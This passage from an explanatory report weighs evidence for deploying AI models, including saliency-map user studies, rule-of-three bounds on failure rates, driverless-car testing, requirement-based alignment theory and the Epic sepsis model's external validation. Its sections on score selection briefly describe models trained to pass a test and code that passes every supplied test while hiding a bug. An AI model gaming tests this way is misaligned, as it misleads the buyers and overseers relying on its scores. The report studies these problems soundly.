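| People with AI advice alone | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

In a task where people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.52 would be a gain of about 5 points, and 0.09 a gain of about 1 point. Haag's 0.52 comes from 4,589 participants and the 0.09 from 7,706. Only the 0.09 isolates what the explanation adds. A vendor could truthfully say that doctors with "explainable AI" do much better than doctors without it, even though most of that gain comes from the AI's answer.

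In 2022, Schemmer and colleagues concluded that explanations had no significant effect beyond that of the AI's answer. Haag's estimate is almost the same size, but it is statistically significant because it draws on far more people. Schemmer's analysis also estimated a range of −0.59 to 0.74 for the true effect in a new setting, so a buyer could not rule out that explanations would make decisions considerably worse.

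Even the small gain of 0.09 may be an overestimate. Haag graded each study on its risk of bias, for instance from poor randomisation or from excluding participants after the fact. The average effect of explanations was 0.28 in the studies at high risk, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns, and 0.05 in those at low risk, where it was not statistically significant. The differences between types of explanation could be due to chance. The effect was 0.11 for explanations that show which features mattered, 0.07 for those that give similar examples, and −0.02 for those that describe what would have changed the model's answer.

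The meta-analysis covers only tasks in which a decision is right or wrong, and it does not include how long people took. If saliency maps let a radiologist reach the same readings in half the time, its results would show no effect.

### Which maps persuade experts

In a vendor's maps, faithfulness and agreement with expert knowledge usually vary together or in unknown ways. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) varied them separately in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*

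In one experiment, 22 computer science students and 22 doctors imagined that a company or regulator had hired them to recommend or reject image classifiers. For each classifier, they saw one image, a saliency map and a faithfulness score called the F-score. The map comes from a simple approximation of the classifier's behaviour around that image. The F-score is the share of slightly altered versions of the image for which the approximation and the classifier give the same or a similar output, so a score near 0 means that the map gives almost no information about the classifier.

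Han and colleagues made up the classifiers. They drew the maps in a graphics program, each highlighting either the relevant part of the image or an irrelevant one, and assigned either very high (such as 0.95) or very low (such as 0.05) F-scores. They told participants that every classifier was 97% accurate. Participants answered on a five-point scale, which the researchers scored from −2 ("reject") to 2 ("recommend").

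Students and doctors judged classifiers in three tasks. In the first, the classifiers told male monarch butterflies from females, and the researchers had taught only the students the difference. In the second, the classifiers told monarchs from a similar species, and both groups had learned the difference. The third used chest X-rays showing either pneumonia or a collapsed lung. Nobody received any teaching for it, so the doctors, who were laypeople in the first task, were the experts.

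The table shows how much the average recommendation rose when the map was aligned with expert knowledge rather than unaligned, and when the F-score was high rather than low. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correction for the study's 36 tests.

| Participants | Effect of alignment, high F-score | Effect of alignment, low F-score | Effect of F-score, aligned map | Effect of F-score, unaligned map |
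|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors on X-rays (experts) | 1.81* | 1.11* | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Students on butterfly sex (experts) | 1.50* | 1.05* | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Students on X-rays (laypeople) | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Doctors on butterfly sex (laypeople) | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80* |

Experts clearly preferred classifiers with aligned maps, and this held about equally for doctors and for students who had just learned about butterflies. Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople go by faithfulness instead, but the evidence for that is weak. Only one of the four comparisons was significant, and the students hardly reacted to the F-score on X-rays. It is safer to say that laypeople did not respond to alignment, which they had no way to judge.

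Experts have good reason to reject a classifier if a faithful map shows it using the wrong part of the lung. The 1.11 in the second column is the worrying result. The doctors knew that the map had a very low F-score, so where it pointed was almost no evidence about the classifier, but they still rated the classifier more than a full step higher when the map pointed to the right place. Their trust depended on how plausible the explanation was, and it would not have fallen if the classifier had been using something other than what the map showed. One doctor wrote that the heat maps mattered more than "any F value stats".

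The doctors may have given the F-score some weight. Its effect with an aligned map, 0.82, narrowly missed significance at the corrected threshold of about 0.0014 (which the paper misprints as 0.0001). The doctors had only just learned what an F-score was, and might have given more weight to a familiar measure. Because accuracy was always 97%, the experiment cannot show how people would weigh a good map against poor accuracy, or how much a score for the whole classifier would have to change before they reversed a decision.

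This is a reason for the hospital to have an engineer run the scrambling test before its radiologists see any maps, because a low score printed beside a convincing map may not be enough to warn them.

### Deciding whether a classifier is fit to sell

*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes two experimental designs that resemble a purchasing decision. In one, people see a model's predictions, with or without explanations, and say whether they would trust the model in the real world. The model has a known fault. In the other, people choose between two models with similar test results, only one of which has a fault. Both designs date from a 2016 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues. Each has a correct answer, so researchers can tell whether people's trust was deserved.

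In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) used real classifiers and faults they had introduced. They asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sold animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of four dog breeds, the classifier's predictions and one of three kinds of saliency map. They rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave their reasons.

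One classifier was sound, another had learned from images with wrong labels, and a third had learned to use the background as a clue. The experiment also included classifiers with partly erased settings and images of a kind absent from the training data. The table gives the median ratings for the first three classifiers.

| Saliency map | Sound | Wrong labels | Background clue |
|---|---|---|---|
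| Vanilla Gradients | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad (an average over noisy copies of the image) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Participants rejected the classifier trained on wrong labels. The reasons they gave were overwhelmingly about its predictions, so they would probably have rejected it without any maps. Judging it by its predictions was sensible, since a wrong answer is more direct evidence of a fault than a strange map.

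Buyers most need explanations for faults like a classifier's use of a background clue, because the predictions may not reveal them. Most participants noticed that the maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but they did not reject this classifier as firmly as the others, and some recommended it. With Integrated Gradients, it had the same median rating as the non-faulty classifier.

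The maps did contain relevant information, since all the explanation methods highlighted a misleading background in a separate test with a classifier of birds and dogs. The participants either did not know what to make of a highlighted background or did not think it serious enough to stop a sale. With 54 people, one-point differences between medians may be due to chance. However, the team's 2022 experiment with 200 people also found that explanations made people doubt a flawed classifier but not reject it.

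This suggests giving the buyer's staff a rule before they see any maps. The hospital could decide that if more than a certain number of maps highlight something outside the lungs, an engineer must cover that area and run the classifier again. The radiologists would then only have to report what they see, without each deciding how worried to be.

### When doctors agree with a model too often

Doctors who use a purchased model have to decide case by case whether to follow it. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) studied this with 12 doctors and trainees in dermatology in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. Their model estimated which of 22 visible features, such as "plaque" and "scale", were present in a picture of skin, then used those estimates to decide whether the condition was malignant. The doctors could see the estimates and change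 them with sliders to see whether the diagnosis changed. Half of the doctors also saw saliency maps.

Each doctor diagnosed ten images, of which the model got seven right. On the images where they did not move the sliders, the doctors agreed with the model 81.8% of the time, nearly 12 points more than its accuracy. If the model was also 70% accurate on those images, the doctors must have agreed with a wrong diagnosis in at least 11.8% of those readings. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign of over-trust.

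It could also have happened without any trust. The study did not record what the doctors would have answered alone, and a hard image may mislead a doctor and a model in the same way. Overall, the doctors were right 78.3% of the time and the model 70%, so the doctors must have corrected its mistakes more often than they overruled its correct answers.

On the images where they used the sliders, the doctors agreed with the model's original diagnosis 65.6% of the time. Furby and colleagues suggest that using the sliders brought the doctors' trust closer to the model's true accuracy. But the doctors chose when to use the sliders, and probably used them when they already doubted the diagnosis. A fair test would have assigned the sliders at random. All 12 doctors had both the feature estimates and the sliders, so the study cannot show what each added on its own.

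A companion study did include participants who saw no explanations. In it, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from one of two models. One model chose the best move about 99% of the time in testing and the other about 81%. With the better model, players made the best move 84.6% of the time if they saw no explanation and 91.0% if they saw how the model had read the cards. With the worse model, the figures were 78.1% and 81.4%.

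Explanations improved decisions in this study, partly because players had been relying too little on the better model. They followed it only about 80% of the time, although it was almost always right, so nearly anything that made them follow it more would have helped. The smaller gain with the worse model is more interesting, but the evidence for it is weak. Across both models combined, the improvement was barely statistically significant (p = 0.042), in a one-sided test that was one of many in the study. Giving players sliders as well did not clearly improve accuracy further.

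### Reading the explanation or checking the evidence

An explanation can also change how much checking people do. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to check with an AI system. One claim was that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. The system labelled each claim true or false and showed how certain it was. Participants could click once to open either of the two documents it had used, and had five minutes to decide whether to use the system's judgement or do more research.

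One group saw a written explanation of the verdict. A second saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, which showed where the documents agreed or conflicted. The third saw only the verdict and the certainty figure. The table compares the groups.

| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the system's judgement when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
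| Used it when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Rated helpfulness, from 1 to 5 | 3.88 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| Opened both documents for every claim | 57% | 55% | 83% |

Participants found both kinds of explanation more helpful than none, but neither kind significantly affected their trust or how often they used the system's judgement. The small differences followed the same pattern as the radiologist's 100 disputed X-rays. Participants used both right and wrong judgements slightly more often when given an explanation of the verdict, and slightly less often when given an explanation of the uncertainty.

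The largest difference was that people who saw an explanation were much less likely to open all the documents. Their decisions were not noticeably worse, perhaps because many of them still read one document, or because the explanations summarised the documents well enough. Skipping documents could lead to worse decisions if the system wrote convincing but inaccurate summaries.

Participants who trusted the system more also tended to use the explanations more (a correlation of 0.26) and the documents less (−0.29). Trust could be the cause or the effect. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", which suggests that for some people distrust came before checking. If so, a vendor who raises users' trust may also reduce the checking that protects them from the model's mistakes. The correlations are small, though, and some of the paper's figures on trust are not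 easy to reconcile. The paper reports that trust and following the system were positively correlated across all participants (0.425) but negatively correlated within each of the three groups.

### Conditions in which explanations helped

The fact-checking experiment also supports a more hopeful view, because its participants checked the evidence far more than people usually do. Across the groups, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies cited by Warren and colleagues, where the evidence was behind a link to another website, only 10 to 28% of people clicked. Participants who saw explanations said that comparing these with the documents helped them spot errors in the system's reasoning. An explanation seems most likely to prevent over-reliance when a person can check it quickly against something other than the model.

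The experiment does not prove this, because it had no group without access to the documents. The conditions were also unusual. The system was wrong about half of the claims, which may have made participants more suspicious than they would be of a product that is usually right, and they were instructed to treat the documents as reasonably reliable.

Saliency maps differ in how easy they are to check. If the hospital used a classifier for broken bones, a map might point to a thin fracture line that the radiologist missed, and she could confirm it in seconds. A coloured patch over the lower lung next to the word "pneumonia" shows her where to look, but she still has to decide whether the shadow there is pneumonia or something else. The map saves her little work, and its main effect may be to make the answer look better supported.

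Explanations can also help when a system adapts them to the user's trust. Srinivasan and Thomason tested an assistant that gave reasons for its advice when the user had just reported low trust, and reasons the advice might be wrong when trust was high. In experiments with doctors and with laypeople answering science questions, this reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. These are the best results across several conditions, so a buyer should expect smaller gains. Forcing users to pause before answering also reduced over-reliance, but not under-reliance.

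In the main experiments, the assistant was a simulation that drew its answers at random with a set chance of being right. It had no reasoning for an explanation to reveal, so the benefit must have come from making people think again about the problem. That benefit is real, but it does not show that the explanations helped anyone understand a model, and a hospital could get the same benefit without faithful saliency maps.

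The method would also be hard to use in a hospital. Participants learned the correct answer after every problem and reported their trust each time. A radiologist may wait days to find out whether a patient had pneumonia, or never find out, and would soon tire of rating her trust in the classifier after every case. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour instead, but their estimates were not accurate enough.

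### Testing explanations on the hospital's own staff

The average effects in the meta-analyses are too small and too variable for a hospital to predict how the vendor's maps would affect its radiologists. The hospital could test this by having them read each X-ray alone, then showing them the classifier's answer, with a map for a random half of the cases, and recording their final readings. It could then compare how often they accepted right and wrong advice with and without a map.

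Such a test needs many X-rays because the most informative cases, those in which the radiologists were right at first and the classifier was wrong, are rare. Suppose each half contains 50 of these cases. If the radiologists switch to the wrong answer in 15 of them without maps and 25 with maps, the difference is barely statistically significant. A classifier that is 93% accurate makes about 50 mistakes in 700 X-rays, so the hospital would need at least 1,400 X-rays in total, and more if the radiologists make some of the same mistakes at first.

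The hospital could save time by choosing archived X-rays that the classifier is known to get wrong. But if the classifier were wrong on half of the test cases, the radiologists would soon learn to doubt it and might overrule it far more readily than they would in normal work.

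## What tests before deployment can establish in theory

The hospital must decide how much weight to give any test result, such as a pass, a percentage or a run of cases without an error. For simple tests, it can work this out with probability theory if it knows a few numbers or is willing to assume them.

### A pass or fail as a diagnostic test

Doctors know that a positive blood test does not always mean disease, and the same reasoning works for a test of models. Imagine 1,000 candidate models, 10% of which have a serious flaw. The test fails 90% of the flawed models and passes 80% of the sound ones:

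| | Fail | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

Of the 730 models that pass, 10 are flawed, or 1.4%. Of the 270 that fail, 90 are flawed, or 33%. A pass lowers the probability that a model is flawed from 10% to 1.4%, but a model that fails is still more likely to be sound than flawed. A buyer with plenty of other candidates can drop a model that fails, but one with no other candidate should look for a flaw before rejecting it.

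For an alignment score, all three inputs are usually uncertain. The share of flawed models is the hardest to estimate, because nobody keeps a count. If half of the candidates were flawed, 11% of those that passed would be flawed, not 1.4%. Researchers have measured detection rates for some tests, but mostly on flaws they planted themselves. If a test caught only 30% of the accidental flaws in real products, 8.9% of the models that passed would be flawed, only slightly less than the 10% before testing. The pass rate for sound models is also hard to measure, because someone first has to establish which models are sound.

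A second test helps only if it catches flaws that the first one missed. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, 577 models would pass both tests and one of them would be flawed, a 0.2% risk that a passing model is flawed. But if both tests relied on saliency maps that cannot reveal a blurred background, all ten flawed models that passed the first test might also pass the second. The risk would then be 1.7%, slightly higher than after one test, because the second test would also have rejected 144 sound models.

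When a flaw is rare, a tiny error in one input can completely change the conclusion. *The First Positive* (2022) discusses a medical test for a condition that affects 1 person in 250,000. The test gave no false alarms in 13,000 people. If its true false alarm rate is zero, every positive result is right, but if the rate is 1 in 13,000, only 4.9% are. A test with the higher rate would still produce a clean record in 13,000 people about 37% of the time, so the record can't establish which rate is correct.

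### The rule of three

A clean record does put a limit on the failure rate, though. If a model fails with probability p on each case, and the cases are independent, the chance of no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. After 300 clean cases, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. A bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean cases. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" for more than 30 cases. It was written for surgeons, some of whom claimed death rates of zero because nobody had died in their series of operations.

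The 95% means that a model with a failure rate at or above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean record. It is not the probability that this model fails less often than the bound. That probability also depends on how common good models are, as in the table above.

A single failure raises the bound from about 3/n to 4.7/n. To claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, a tester would then need about 47,000 cases with no further failure. Only cases in which the failure could have happened count towards n, so a test for missed pneumonias counts only X-rays that show pneumonia. If 1% of X-rays show it, the hospital needs 30,000 X-rays to get 300 relevant cases and, if none is missed, a bound of 1% on the miss rate.

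The tester must also be able to recognise a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who see "no side effects" in a drug trial to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for them. If an automatic grader detects only half of a chatbot's harmful answers and flags none in n answers, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is 6/n.

### Millions of miles without a death

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the same reasoning to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, traffic in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

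This distance is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances needed to estimate a failure rate to within 20% and to show that driverless cars fail 20% less often than people do. The last calculation allows a 20% chance that the test misses a real improvement of that size.

| Purpose of the test | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
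|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than this, with no failures during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than that of human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The hundred cars would need about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot show that the cars cause few enough deaths before they are released, and they recommend adding simulations, staged scenarios and pilot studies. Cars in service can supply many more miles, but only after someone has decided to release them.

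A developer could do much less test driving by counting crashes and inferring deaths from them. This works only if the proportion of crashes that kill someone is the same for driverless cars as for human drivers. A car that avoided most minor crashes but sometimes failed to detect a pedestrian would look much safer than it was.

The rule of three also assumes that the cases are independent, meaning that the result of one does not help predict the result of another. A developer might write 300 questions and have a program reword each one 100 times. If the model responds the same way to every version of a question, the 30,000 clean answers amount to only 300 cases, and the bound is 1 in 100, not 1 in 10,000.

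The test cases must also represent the cases the model will be used on. An error-free record on X-rays from the fixed scanner provides no bound on the error rate for images from the portable machine. The model and the way people use it must also stay the same, as Lorenzo Strigini noted about the driving calculation in a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Strictly, every update resets the count to zero unless the developer can show that the update didn't change the relevant behaviour.

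### From a bound to a decision

Whether a bound is low enough depends on the use. Let B be the average benefit of using the model once, compared with doing without it, and H the average harm when it fails. At a failure rate of p, each use gains B − pH on average, so the model is worth deploying when

p < B/H

Suppose that hospital staff could use the same language model to draft meeting notes or to recommend drug doses. The amounts here are invented:

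| | Meeting notes | Drug doses |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit per use | $1 | $10 |
| Harm per failure | $20 | $1,000,000 |
| Failure rate must be below | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Clean cases needed | 60 | 300,000 |

If the model has handled 3,000 cases of each kind without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1 in 1,000 for each kind. That is one-fiftieth of the failure rate acceptable for meeting notes. For drug doses, failures at that rate would cost an average of $1,000 per use, against a benefit of $10.

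The hospital could reduce the harm instead of testing for longer. If a pharmacist checked every dose and caught 99% of the errors, the average harm per failure would fall to $10,000. Paying for her time might cut the benefit to $5. The failure rate would then have to be below 1 in 2,000, which takes only 6,000 clean cases to show. But she would have to keep catching 99% of the errors after months of seeing almost nothing but correct doses.

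A hospital that deploys the model accepts some trade-off between injuries and time saved, even if it never writes one down, though many people would object to putting a price on an injury. A more serious problem is that B and H are averages over everyone, so a model that saved the staff time and harmed only patients would pass as long as the total came out positive.

A buyer who treats the upper bound as an estimate of the failure rate can make a worse choice. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that trying to be conservative in this way may backfire in decision calculations. For example, an old model has failed 10 times in 3,000 cases, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.6%. A new model has no failures in 300 cases, which gives a bound of 1%. A buyer who compared the bounds would keep the old model, although the new one may well be safer and has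 just had less testing. The paper recommends using all available information about the failure rate, including what was known before the test, and considering the whole range of plausible values.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the estimate becomes even more overcautious when a buyer adds several bounds together. If a system can fail in three ways and each has produced no failures in 3,000 cases, the 95% bound on each rate is 1 in 1,000, and adding the three gives 3 in 1,000. The 95% bound on the total, calculated jointly, is still 1 in 1,000, because three failure rates that added up to more than that would probably have produced at least one failure.

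Waiting for more evidence can also lead to more deaths. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) considers the possibility that a less demanding safety standard would let driverless cars become safer than the average human driver sooner, and so save more lives overall. It weighs this against the risk that early crashes would cause a public backlash and stop the industry.

These calculations all use an average harm per failure, which an accuracy score does not provide. Suppose model A makes 500 mistakes in 10,000 uses, each costing $20. Model B makes 200, but one of them costs $1 million and the rest cost $20 each. B is 98% accurate and A is 95%, yet B's mistakes cost about $100 per use and A's cost $1. B would probably still do better in a test of 1,000 cases, because the test has a 90% chance of including none of B's million-dollar mistakes.

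### Requirements as a sample

Testing for rare, severe failures separately, each against its own limit, is one way to keep an average score from hiding them. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) builds a mathematical theory on this idea. Its example is a driving system that learns by imitating people. The system can raise its average score by predicting more exactly where a person would steer on a wide, empty road, while getting worse at avoiding rare hazards.

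In this theory, a requirement has three parts: a way of measuring failure, a set of situations to measure it in, and a limit. For example, a requirement might be that a car fails to stop fully at no more than 1% of stop signs. Doing better than the limit earns no extra credit, so good steering on empty roads cannot make up for a collision.

Nobody can write down every requirement for safe driving, so Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua treat the requirements that a developer does write down as a sample from a larger population. Developers train the model on some of these requirements and test it on others to see whether its success extends to requirements it wasn't trained on.

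They measure this with the "misalignment gap". For each requirement, the model gets a penalty:

Penalty = (failure rate − limit)² if the failure rate is above the limit, and 0 otherwise

Misalignment gap = average penalty over all requirements − average penalty over the training requirements

If a model meets all its training requirements but exceeds the limit by 0.3 on a fifth of all requirements, its gap is 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.018. A small gap alone is not enough, because a model that did equally badly on the training requirements and on the full set would have a gap of zero.

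With the simplest method in the paper, estimating the gap to within 0.1 at 95% confidence takes 3,506 new requirements and about 70,000 test cases, and the estimate would still be far too imprecise to distinguish 0.018 from zero. A more efficient method needs fewer cases, but Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that, in the worst case, every method needs about a hundred times as many requirements for ten times the precision.

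The paper also describes a smaller test, which a model passes only if it meets every requirement in a new random sample. For instance, a developer draws 120 requirements and tests the model on 35 cases of each, 4,200 in total. If the model exceeds the limit by over 10 percentage points on more than 5% of all requirements, it has at most a 5% chance of passing. The rule of three would give 60 requirements for a 5% bound (3/0.05). The paper's formula doubles this because 35 cases may miss a violation up to half the time.

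The 10-point margin makes this version unsuitable for severe harms. If a requirement allowed a classifier to miss no more than 1 in 1,000 collapsed lungs, missing 10% of them would not count as a violation, because that is within the margin. Reducing the margin to a tenth of a point would take about 350,000 cases per requirement.

The guarantee also assumes that the developer fixed the model before the test, drew the requirements at random and used new, independent cases. Above all, it covers only the population the requirements came from. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to build a population that captures what people want. A list of 500 requirements could contain many near-duplicates and nothing about children, and an AI system that generated the list could share blind spots with the model it was testing. The theory also does not yet explain how many training requirements a model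 needs before it will do well on new ones.

### When the score selects the model

A developer who tries many models and keeps the one with the best score breaks the assumption that the model was fixed before the test. Suppose a hospital tests 20 classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 90%, on separate samples of 200 X-rays. The best classifier will score about 94% by chance alone, but its accuracy on new X-rays will be about 90%.

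If the classifiers do differ, choosing the one with the highest score is still sensible, but the score will be higher than that classifier's true accuracy. If true accuracies typically vary by 2 points around 90%, the top classifier would score about 95% but have a true accuracy of about 92.5%. More of the top score is due to luck when the test is smaller or there are more candidates.

Test records without failures have the same weakness. A model whose failure rate is exactly at the rule-of-three bound of 3/n has a 5% chance of passing without a failure. If ten vendors offer such models, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The bound is also no longer guaranteed if a developer fixes each failure and repeats the same cases until the model passes them all, because the fixes have fitted the model to those cases. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua advise a fresh independent test, or an analysis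 that allows for the selection, whenever someone uses the results to choose or change a model.

Testing on new cases corrects for luck, but if developers make the score itself a target, it may still rise without any improvement in what it was supposed to measure. Economists call this Goodhart's law, and it can happen without anyone intending it. The chest X-ray classifiers that researchers trained to produce better maps may be an example. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua mention a model whose fast code passes every supplied test but contains a bug that none of them would reveal.

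In the example of 1,000 models, the test failed 90 of the 100 flawed ones. If vendors trained their models to pass it and half of those 90 then passed, 55 flawed models would pass along with the 720 sound ones. The chance that a model that passed is flawed would rise from 1.4% to 7.1%, even though the test had not changed. A buyer can guard against this by adding a different kind of test that the vendors did not train for, and by periodically checking whether models with high scores still make fewer errors.

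### Testing the model without its surroundings

Even a large test of a fixed model may not cover the system that people will use. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, express the difficulty as a formula:

B = f(M, S, C)

How a system behaves in use depends on the model, the surrounding software (such as standing instructions, memory and the screen) and the context (including the users, their task and who supervises them). Two clinics might use the same language model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes each question straight to the model. The other has the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it answers. A test of the model alone gives both clinics the same score, so it cannot show which has the safer system.

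The logic is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish how much a model's surroundings affect its behaviour. If the effect were usually small, testing the model alone would give a good approximation of its behaviour in deployment.

Vishwarupe and colleagues first looked at what existing tests cover by having two outside coders rate 16 benchmarks on eight features of interaction, from 0 (absent) to 2 (explicitly measured). All 16 got 0 for verification support, meaning that none measured whether a model helps its user check the answer, for example by stating its assumptions or citing evidence. Fifteen also got 0 for whether the user can steer how the model works.

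The coders followed a strict rule. One of them gave a benchmark called HELM a 1 for its explanation measures, but the final rating was 0 because those measures serve researchers rather than users. The selection also covered only well-known benchmarks and a few on interaction. Experiments with people, such as the fact-checking experiment, do study whether explanations help them check answers, but the scores developers usually publish don't include those results.

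To find out whether this gap matters, Vishwarupe and colleagues gave three models 15 questions about medicine, law and technology, each under four sets of standing instructions. Two raters scored the resulting 180 transcripts without knowing which instructions the model had been given. The table shows the average score for verification support, on a scale from 0 to 2, for the 12 questions that left out important details.

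| Instructions | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| Ask for missing details first | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Propose a plan and wait for approval | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| State confidence, assumptions and ways to check | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Claude scored the maximum on all 12 questions when given the instructions to support checking, but those instructions made no difference to GPT-4o's average. Llama's average was highest when it simply answered, though the differences between its four averages were not statistically significant. A hospital that found good instructions for one model therefore could not assume they would work after switching to another.

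The experiment is small, with 12 transcripts behind each average. Claude's jump is less surprising because the instructions asked for almost exactly what the raters were looking for. GPT-4o's lack of response to the instructions is harder to explain, because the paper includes an example conversation, from outside the blinded experiment, in which GPT-4o follows the same kind of instructions and lists its confidence, its assumptions and ways to check. The raters judged only whether the text offered such help, and no users took part, so the experiment cannot show whether users would catch more errors. It varied the model and the instructions but hardly tested the effect of context.

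A test of the model alone can underestimate how well a deployed system will do, as well as overestimate it. Vishwarupe and colleagues also suggest that a deployed system can do no better than evidence about the model alone indicates, but their own results contradict this, because Claude did far better with the right instructions than without them.

One objection is that companies already test their live systems by tracking what users do and comparing two versions on different groups of users. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that the usual measures, such as clicks, completed tasks and returning customers, show whether a system serves the company's goals. A task may count as completed even if the user accepted a wrong answer without checking it. They agree with a stronger form of the objection, that researchers should standardise the testing companies already do.

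The reply is convincing about clicks but does not rule out live testing with better measures. For example, a hospital could follow up its patients and count missed pneumonias. The stronger reason not to rely on live testing alone is that some patients would have to be harmed before the hospital learned that the failure rate was too high.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that claims made before or after release use a profile instead of a single score. The profile names the model, the software around it, the context and the properties tested, and "not measured" is an acceptable entry. The hospital's profile might record that version 3 of the classifier, shown without saliency maps to radiologists on the day shift, missed 6 of 50 pneumonias on images from the fixed scanner. For the night shift and the portable machine, the entry would be "not measured".

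## Evidence from medicine and driving: field studies, trials and monitoring

The hospital can fill in the entries marked "not measured" only by trying the classifier on its own patients. This becomes riskier as the classifier has more influence over their care, so medical researchers usually proceed in stages. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a paper on choosing drugs for an irregular heartbeat, sets out a typical order: the developer's own tests, tests on data from other places and later dates, a silent run in which no clinician sees the predictions, a small study of clinicians using them, a randomised trial, and monitoring after release.

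### External validation: a warning system for sepsis

Early treatment of sepsis saves lives, so hospitals want a warning before doctors notice it. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies medical records software to many US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of hospitals installed it.

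*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. Epic's fact sheet had given a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* (Becker's Hospital Review).

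Patient Safety Solutions also reports that the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83% in the study. In 1,000 hospital stays, 70 patients would have sepsis, and the model would flag 23 of them and miss 47. It would also raise about 158 false alarms among the other 930 patients, so only about one alert in eight would be for a patient with sepsis.

MedCity News (2021) reported that the model was "only classifying patients correctly 63% of the time". This misreads the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients. By the figures above, the model classified about 80% of patients correctly, fewer than the 93% that a program would get right by never raising an alert.

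Epic's figures differ from 0.63 partly because Epic defined sepsis differently. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to matter to patients. The Michigan team also excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. This makes a large difference because the model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the patient's score rises, and without the exclusion that higher score would count as a correct prediction of what the doctor already suspected.

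*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes the same effect. The model's reported success rate was 87% overall but only 53% on data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. These percentages are probably AUCs, in which case the second is barely better than guessing. In several external tests at other hospitals, the model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

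External validation can therefore reveal that a model depends on local habits or a convenient definition of success, which the developer's own tests can miss because they share them. It is also fairly inexpensive and puts no patients at risk, since researchers can use existing records. In this case, its main drawback was that the result appeared only after hundreds of hospitals had installed the model.

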